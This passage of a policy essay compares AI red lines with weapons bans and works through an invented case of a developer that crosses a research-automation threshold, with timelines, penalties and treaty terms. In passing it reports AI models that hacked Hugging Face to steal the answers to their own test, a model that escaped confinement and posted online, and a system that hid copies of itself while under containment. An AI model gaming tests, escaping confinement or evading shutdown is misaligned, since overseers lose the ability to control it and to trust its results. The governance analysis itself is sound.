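Six of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried that whoever first automated AI research could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Such a lead would make cheating both more tempting and harder to punish. In the earlier repeated-game example, cheating benefited a state only if the gain was more than nine times its loss in a single period. If cheating also gave the state an even chance of a lead so large that nobody could punish it, its expected loss would halve, and the gain would only have to be more than 4.5 times the single-period loss.

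AI may not offer a lead like this. Interviewees raised doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews, for reasons such as shortages of computing power. If progress stays gradual, a violator may gain a head start of only months, and its rivals could still respond.

Some red lines also forbid things that no developer wants, such as a model's escape. The company gains only by saving time and money on precautions, much as a factory does when it neglects safety rules. Developers may even prefer a shared limit. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Endorsing a statement is easy, but their support suggests that the companies fear falling behind more than they object to slowing down.

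### Whether anyone is revolted

Pictures of gassed children were a major reason for the American strike on Syria in 2017. A score on a capability test has no victims, which may be why the Fudan paper drew so little reaction while Grok's fake nude images led to an EU ban.

Visible victims do not guarantee outrage at AI. On 28 February 2026 a missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that traced the strike to Maven, an AI targeting platform the Pentagon uses, which had processed old data listing the school as a military site. People horrified by the strike could still blame the outdated data or the officers who relied on it, without concluding that the strike involved an AI red line.

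A prohibition can hold without revulsion. An underground nuclear test usually produces no visible victims, yet North Korea is the only country to have announced one since 1998. Other governments refrain from testing partly because the line is clear and they expect rivals to test too if they do. An AI threshold could work the same way, but only if it were precise and governments cared about the consequences of crossing it.

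### Companies instead of states

Weapons treaties bind states and, through them, companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention prohibits the state from doing, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. An AI treaty could work the same way. So far, though, most of the limits on leading AI models have been written by the companies that build them.

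A company is in one way easier to punish than a state, because its home government can fine it, close it or prosecute its managers, but the government has to be willing to do so. Russia protected Assad in the Security Council to serve its own interests, and a government might likewise protect an AI company it considered essential to competing with a rival. A company can also try to move to a more permissive country.

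### The gene-edited babies of 2018

The closest precedent for a researcher crossing a scientific line comes from genetics. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed a third edited baby. Most scientists thought it was far too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, partly because the girls could pass any editing mistakes on to their own children.

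Experts quickly and widely condemned He Jiankui's work as reckless. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, for violating medical regulations (Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two pioneers of the editing technique CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. China later made implanting such embryos a crime. Governments never agreed on a worldwide moratorium, and in 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year ban (Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*).

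Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since, although several companies have wanted to make one. Undark (2026) counts three American start-ups that were considering it in 2025:

- Bootstrap Bio, which may have planned trials in Honduras to avoid American rules, ceased operations late that year.
- Manhattan Genomics shut in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the new company hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.
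- Preventive, in San Francisco, aims to edit embryos to create a baby, according to a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed by KQED.

The rule has therefore held for eight years, but punishment may explain only part of this. The companies that closed did so over money and internal conflict, and the technique still works badly. In June 2026 Columbia University researchers reported using a newer form of editing on embryos not intended for pregnancy. Most of the edited embryos ended up with different DNA in different cells.

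The rule is also less settled than it was. American regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, but some observers expect the Trump administration to relax them (NPR, 2025). South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidelines on the practice in 2025 after criticism, and a new consultation began in October 2026 (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). That month, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still calling for credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

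The case is encouraging for AI in one respect, because others kept obeying the rule even though nobody could undo He's experiment. But He was an individual whose government disowned him, and nobody else lost ground by refusing to copy him. Neither would be true of a large AI company that crossed a line and gained a lead. He also announced what he had done, whereas a company might keep a violation secret. Even after his announcement, nobody has independently assessed the children's health, as Zimmer (2026) points out.

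### What AI researchers think of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

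They were nonetheless split on whether to set red lines for it. A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw three difficulties. A precise threshold, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. Compliance would be hard to check, which one company researcher called "a nightmare". Timing is also difficult, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

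Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The history of weapons bans suggests that transparency is necessary but not enough. For years Ukraine reported that it still held mines it should already have destroyed, and the other treaty members did little about it.

The study is better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and the recruiters looked for people who had already worked on or thought about the subject. A single researcher devised the categories, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some participants' views.

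### Whether to draw lines that nobody enforces

The AI policy researcher David Manheim objects to red lines that nobody enforces. In *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, he argues that when a model reaches a supposed limit, people start arguing about definitions and the companies carry on. He notes that early proposals treated letting AI act independently online as an obvious danger, and that companies now sell this as a product.

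Manheim thinks that each line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. He worries that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would see it as one more crossed line rather than an emergency. He supports red lines that governments can enforce, and would first make sure governments can monitor AI systems and shut them down.

Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim had cited, replied that a murder does not make criminal law unnecessary. But criminal law has police and courts, which makes the analogy weaker than it looks. Rules that had neither support his position better. The 1925 ban on using gas had no inspectors, yet it gave governments a basis for rebuilding the prohibition after Halabja. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty against cluster munitions has damaged the reputations of countries that use them, even though Russia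 and Ukraine have both done so openly. In American universities, what one scientist called a "gentleman's agreement" limited embryo editing for years without strict oversight. She thinks the Columbia team may have broken it, so it may also show how such agreements end.

Unenforced rules have worked best when few actors badly wanted to break them. Manheim's objection is therefore strongest for limits on the most valuable AI abilities, where a company that stops alone could lose its position, and weaker for acts that bring little profit and a lot of disgrace. A line can also be worth drawing before anyone can enforce it if its supporters use the time to build the means of enforcement. Obama's warning to Assad did not prevent the chemical attack on Ghouta, so supporters should avoid announcing consequences they cannot deliver.

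### The red lines most like weapons bans

Uses, behaviours and capabilities fit the six assumptions differently:

| Assumption | Forbidden use | Forbidden behaviour | Forbidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Usually | Doubtful if the system escapes control | Usually, while the model stays with its developer |
| Can be undone | Others can stop further use | Only while someone can shut the system down | Not after release or theft |
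| Can be seen | Often, through victims | Through logs, if someone reads and reports them | Only through tests |
| Small gain | For some uses | Yes, but neglecting precautions may pay | Often not |
| Revulsion | Strong when there are victims | Depends on the harm | Weak |
| State as violator | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

AI bans most closely resemble weapons bans when they prohibit uses that harm identifiable people. Someone chooses to commit the act, the victims can testify, and the violator usually gains little that others would fight to keep. The EU's ban on nudification apps is the clearest current example. Military uses of AI resemble the use of weapons in that states are the ones responsible, but the gain may be larger and AI's part in the harm is harder to see, as at Minab.

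Limits on AI capabilities resemble weapons bans the least, but careful wording can make them more similar. Von Wendt suggests that red lines should be rules for developers' decisions, such as how much computing power they may use for training and which safety tests they must run. An inspector could prove much more easily that a company had skipped a required test than that its model was too dangerous to exist.

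## Responding to a crossed AI threshold: a worked case

The case in this section is invented, but it draws on real proposals, laws and incidents. It concerns a limit on an AI capability, the kind of red line least like a weapons ban.

Suppose five states and eight developers have agreed not to run any AI system above a certain level of autonomous AI research ability. The test is a sealed set of 40 research projects, each about a month's work for an experienced researcher. A system that can complete half of them without human help crosses the threshold. Developers may run such a system to test it, but not to do research. An outside evaluator then reports that one developer's unreleased model completed 26 of the 40 projects, and that the developer has been using it for the company's own research for two weeks.

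Nobody has been hurt and the model has not escaped, so existing law might not require a report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, mostly require developers to report an incident only after it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that would trigger an international response at once, as a single case of smallpox does under World Health Organization rules. Their list covers help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights and loss of control, but not research ability, so the parties in the invented case have had to write their own trigger.

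They have also agreed on a timetable:

| When | Step | Who could do it today | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Save the evidence and stop the research | The developer, or its cloud provider if it rents chips | The same work restarts under another name |
| Days 1 to 10 | Check the report | A second evaluator, if the developer consents | The developer hands over an altered model or incomplete logs |
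| Day 12 | Name the developer and its government | Any government, or an evaluator free to publish | Officials mention "an incident" and name nobody |
| Day 14 | Declare jointly that the rule stands | Governments and rival developers | The statement expresses concern but never mentions a violation |
| Days 14 to 90 | Impose costs in stages | The home government, and states that export chips | A deadline passes and nothing happens |
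| Day 1 to month 6 | Keep rivals from following | The rivals' own governments | Rivals ask for exemptions or shut evaluators out |
| Months 3 to 9 | Let the developer return | Whoever imposed the costs | The terms change during the talks |
| Months 6 to 12 | Revise the line if necessary | The parties to the agreement | The new limit sits just above the best model's score |

### Confirming the report

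Before the report, the parties thought there was a 20 per cent chance that this developer had crossed the line. The evaluator's method catches 80 per cent of real breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent developers. By the base-rate method used earlier for nuclear tests, the chance that the report is right is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise this probability to 98 per cent if it agreed with the first, and lower it only to 46 per cent if it disagreed. A clean second result should therefore lead to a third check rather than an apology.

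Until the second result arrives, the parties should take only steps they can easily reverse. A ten-day pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, assuming the report is right, is more than a quarter of the harm it would do to an innocent developer. Sanctions and public accusations are much harder to take back, so they can wait. Doing nothing for ten days would avoid harming an innocent developer, but it would give a guilty one ten more days of research.

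The second evaluator should use different projects, because running the same 40 again would repeat any flaw in them. It also has to read the usage logs, since a high score alone does not break a rule. On the first day, the first evaluator should record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that the developer cannot substitute a weaker model unnoticed.

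*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most detailed published deadlines for responding to an alleged breach. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above a fixed amount of computation. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

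The council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, much as Russia shielded Syria. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by having both countries run their own intelligence-based checks. The invented agreement instead lets two thirds of the parties order an inspection, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a two-thirds vote to create an attribution team in 2018. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

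A second check would usually need the developer's consent. Schwab and colleagues found that, among the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they mapped, only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

### Containing the system

The developer should stop the research within 24 hours but keep a sealed copy of the model. Deleting the model entirely would remove any risk of theft or escape, but would also destroy the evidence. Letting it keep running under observation would disrupt an innocent developer least, but would allow the research to continue.

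Stopping the model does not undo its two weeks of work. The model may have written better training software or helped train a successor, and the developer could keep using either. The developer therefore has to set aside everything the model produced, and inspectors have to check that nobody is using it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends a similar sequence for systems that have escaped human control. Responders first contain the system, then eliminate the threat, and only then lift the restrictions. Lifting them earlier would put everyone back where they started, for instance because the system had hidden copies of itself. The framework has three classes of response:

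- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts networks or computing more widely.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would probably harm billions of people.

The invented case needs only Class 0, since the model still obeys its developer. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers, which suit accidents and reset quickly, from deliberate escalation against a system that resists. A circuit-breaker fits this case because, if the developer's software cuts off research jobs as soon as a model scores too high, a false alarm causes only a short interruption. Gruetzemacher advises against automatic triggers for most Class 2 measures, because a false alarm there would itself be a catastrophe.

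*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) applies the four phases of Chinese emergency management (prevention, monitoring, response and recovery) to AI. For the response phase, it proposes that the developer suspend access to a dangerous model, even for its own staff, and that cloud providers withdraw the hardware. The paper is mostly about prevention, so it gives less detail on what to do if the developer refuses.

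A developer can choose to stop its own models, as OpenAI did for 11 days in 2026, but forcing an unwilling developer to stop is harder. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that most existing regulation does not cover what AI companies do with models internally. American export controls did restrict internal use in June 2026, when even Anthropic's employees lost access to the two withdrawn models, but a court might not let the government use those controls to stop a company's own research.

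### Naming the developer and its government

Once the second check agrees, the parties name both the developer and its home government. They include the government because it has the power to stop the company and may have known about the breach, even though naming only the company would be easier diplomatically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using reporting duties to separate the company's responsibility from the government's. A government should usually notice a breach on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so if it reports the breach promptly, the company is probably acting alone. If it says nothing, the other parties have reason to suspect that it is protecting the company.

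As with a suspected nuclear test, the parties should state in the announcement how confident they are. If the story leaks before day 12, they can confirm that they are checking a report without saying whether they believe it. If they wait past day 12, they risk leaving the developer's account as the only public one, and it will probably be that the model is impressively capable.

The hypothetical developer admits the facts but says its two weeks of research were "extended testing", which the agreement allows. This is a dispute about how the agreement applies, and the parties should answer the argument on its merits because a tribunal or a sceptical government will eventually ask about it.

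### Declaring that the rule stands

Two days later, the parties issue a joint statement that the act was a violation and that the rule still binds everyone, including the violator. They should spend those two days getting rival developers to sign, because AI developers will pay more attention to other developers than to governments, even though a few governments could agree on stronger wording faster. The parties should also ask the violator's home government to say publicly whether it accepts the rule. If its answer is that no country can accept such a rule, as it might be, the parties should know that before they choose penalties.

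*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) plans for a world in which no state can switch off another's AI chips. A great power would then face few material penalties, and its main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to its reputation. If the statement responding to a crossed threshold avoids the word "violation", it removes much of that reason to comply.

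### Imposing costs in stages

The deterrence condition from the Syrian case can set the size of the penalty. Suppose the model tripled the developer's pace of research. In two weeks, the developer did six weeks' work and gained a four-week lead. A four-week halt would only cancel that lead. If a violator has an even chance of being punished, the halt must last more than eight weeks for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

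The parties therefore set these stages:

1. On day 14, the developer begins a ten-week halt to its largest training runs, with inspectors on site at its own expense.
2. On day 45, if it has obstructed the inspectors, it moves a quarter of its chips to a monitored site where it cannot use them.
3. On day 90, if it is still obstructing them, the other parties stop selling chips to the company. They extend this to the whole country if the home government is protecting it.

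The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further. Once the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, states must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests more technical penalties, such as revoking a company's licence to use large amounts of computing power or making its chips deactivate themselves. Self-deactivation would be fast and hard to evade, but only if manufacturers had built it into the chips.

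The parties also have to choose between automatic penalties and a vote at each stage. Voting lets them correct mistakes, but it also gives the violator's friends repeated chances to protect it. In the hypothetical agreement, each stage takes effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties vote to stop it.

### Keeping rivals from following

The other seven developers now know that such a model is possible and that somebody has used one. One of them may ask to run its own model until the violator has lost its advantage. Granting the request would be fair in a narrow sense, but it would add a second violation and make the next request harder to refuse.

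A halt is safer than making the violator share its results with everyone. Sharing would end the violator's lead at once rather than gradually, but it would also give every rival research that the agreement meant to prevent. Rivals will tolerate a halt only if they can see that it is real, so the inspectors should confirm it to them daily, starting with the first day's pause. A senior official should also telephone the developer most likely to copy the violator, without waiting for the joint statement.

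The rivals' home governments have more influence over them than foreign governments do. In the United States, this influence is partly informal. According to Kahn and Forlini, OpenAI said it had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 at the government's request.

### Terms for return and withdrawal

A developer that cannot regain its rights has little reason to cooperate. The invented agreement therefore includes terms for regaining them, published in advance. The developer must finish its ten-week halt, account for everything the model produced and pass an independent inspection. It regains half of its rights immediately afterward and the rest after six months of on-site monitoring. Restoring rights in stages avoids the problem the OPCW had with its all-or-nothing conditions for Syria.

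Finke's paper is about when everyone can safely relax a limit on AI training, but its criteria also suit a violator's return. A good condition is accurate, meaning it is met only when the danger has passed, and easy to verify. These goals conflict. Everyone can tell when ten weeks are over, but a company might spend them preparing to resume. "The company is now trustworthy" would be more accurate, but nobody could verify it. An incident-free record is only weak evidence of safety, so the invented terms combine a fixed period with an inspection.

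The June export controls are a real example of return terms. The US government imposed them after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It lifted them once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for rating how serious such workarounds are. These conditions were sensible, and the parties to an agreement could publish similar ones in advance.

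The violator's government might prefer to leave the agreement. The two published proposals treat withdrawal very differently:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the agreement | Unlimited | 5 years, which the parties can extend by 2 |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Before leaving | Remove or disable all large groups of AI chips | Cite extraordinary events |
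| After leaving | Other states may still use force to stop dangerous AI work | No special duties |
| When limits end | Once the danger has passed | On conditions that a new body proposes and the parties accept |

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

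The draft treaty hardly gives states a right to leave, because a state that gives up its chips and remains open to attack gains very little by leaving. These terms protect the ban, but Finke warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. The Mine Ban Treaty's wartime bar on leaving backfired in a similar way. A compromise would be to let a state withdraw on a few months' notice while keeping it liable for violations it had already committed.

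### Revising the line

The developer's defence exposes a fault in the agreement, which allows testing but does not say how long a test may last. The parties decide to limit tests to 72 hours and forbid companies to use anything a model produces during a test. Leaving the wording alone and relying on common sense would avoid any appearance of rewarding the violator, but the next developer would use the same excuse.

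They make this change in month 6, after the halt has ended, and it applies only to future conduct. They publish the old and new wording side by side with their reasons. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the policy director of the evaluation group METR feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm. That worry applies to a revision that lifts the limit to just above the best existing model, but not to one that tightens the rule.

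Limits on computing power need revision even if nobody breaks them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after three years a model trained within a fixed limit could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the limit was set. After five years, the multiple would be 243. The draft treaty tries to slow this by banning research into more efficient methods. It also lets a technical body adjust the limits between the treaty's conferences, which are held every three years, although the executive council can veto the changes. Finke's five-year agreement would need a similar way to revise its limits.

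### Whether heavy enforcement causes conflict or concealment

Critics can point out that a treaty authorising attacks on data centres might start the kind of war it is supposed to prevent. The draft asks members not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, but the country under attack is likely to see it as one. The draft also allows action against non-members, so that country may never have signed the treaty.

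Scher and colleagues reply that states already bomb and sabotage programmes they fear, as the United States and Israel have done in Iran, and that written rules would make abuse less likely. An attacking state would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the council would review the action afterwards. The short deadlines are meant to make waiting for a ruling bearable.

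These rules might restrain an attack on a weak country. They do much less in the most important case, a dispute between the United States and China. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so a threat to do so would be either empty or extremely dangerous. An agreement between them should rely on penalties they would actually use, such as halts and chip restrictions, which is why the invented agreement leaves out force.

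Concealment is the more likely problem. Suppose a developer discovers that it has crossed the line by accident. If it confesses, it pays a penalty *r*. If it hides the breach, it pays a larger penalty *P* with probability *p*. It will confess only if

*r* < *pP*.

If the penalty for a concealed breach, *P*, is 100 and the chance of detection, *p*, is 0.3, the company confesses if the penalty for confessing is below 30. Doubling *P* raises that limit to 60, so a heavier penalty can encourage honesty as long as companies that confess are spared most of it. But if the heavier penalty also makes companies hide their breaches better and *p* falls to 0.1, the limit drops to 20. Raising penalties without improving detection can therefore make companies less likely to confess.

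Several existing proposals would increase the advantage of confessing a violation over getting caught. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without punishing the people involved, because staff are then more honest. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers them asylum. Blameless review should not cover everything, though. A company that deliberately ran a forbidden model for two weeks should not escape a penalty by describing it frankly afterwards.

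### Whether a shock can be relied on

No agreement like the invented one exists. Many people who want one hope that a "warning shot", a frightening but limited AI incident, will persuade governments to act, and the events of 2026 tested that hope.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the escape mentioned earlier, in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to their own test. By 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had responded with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). On 3 August, the leaders of a House subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records.

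New law did not follow quickly. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure, pressing for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model. In mid-September, technology executives were asking for rules while Trump and Congress showed no hurry to act (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) noted that members of the new Congress wanted AI rules but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

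The hack may not have been the main cause of the most promising bill, a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites anonymous sources who said that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill.

Earlier incidents had much less effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several. Hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that a model had escaped confinement and posted on public websites. The essay suggests that the July incident drew attention partly because the companies themselves emphasised it. If so, a company can also make a warning shot less noticeable, which is a good reason to let outside evaluators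 publish their findings.

People also drew conflicting lessons from the hack. Hugging Face's chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed AI models without restrictions, because commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict such models. An essay in Lawfare argued that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement" for how capable its models are.

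*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a warning shot would slow the race to build human-level AI. In its model, a disaster hurts the leader and the follower alike, so fear of one does not make it better to come second and can even speed up the race. Suppose each developer puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if it wins and 20 per cent if its rival does. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, winning reduces the expected loss by 10. If a warning shot convinces both that the loss would be 200, winning reduces the expected loss by 20, and each has more reason to hurry. The model assumes that somebody will finish the race. A warning shot helps if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

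Shocks can still be useful. A Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues argues that real global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on. The chemical weapons record supports both points, since governments had inspectors and rules ready after Ghouta but not after Halabja.

Agreeing on responses beforehand also risks preparing the parties for the wrong event. But they can begin with modest steps. Scher and colleagues describe six stages, the first two of which consist mainly of declarations, shared information and secure lines of communication. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular exercises in which staff rehearse past incidents and near misses.

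The first ten days of the timetable would be the easiest part to settle now. Governments and developers could agree on who receives a report, what the developer must save, what it must stop doing, and who carries out the second test, even if they cannot yet agree on any sanctions.
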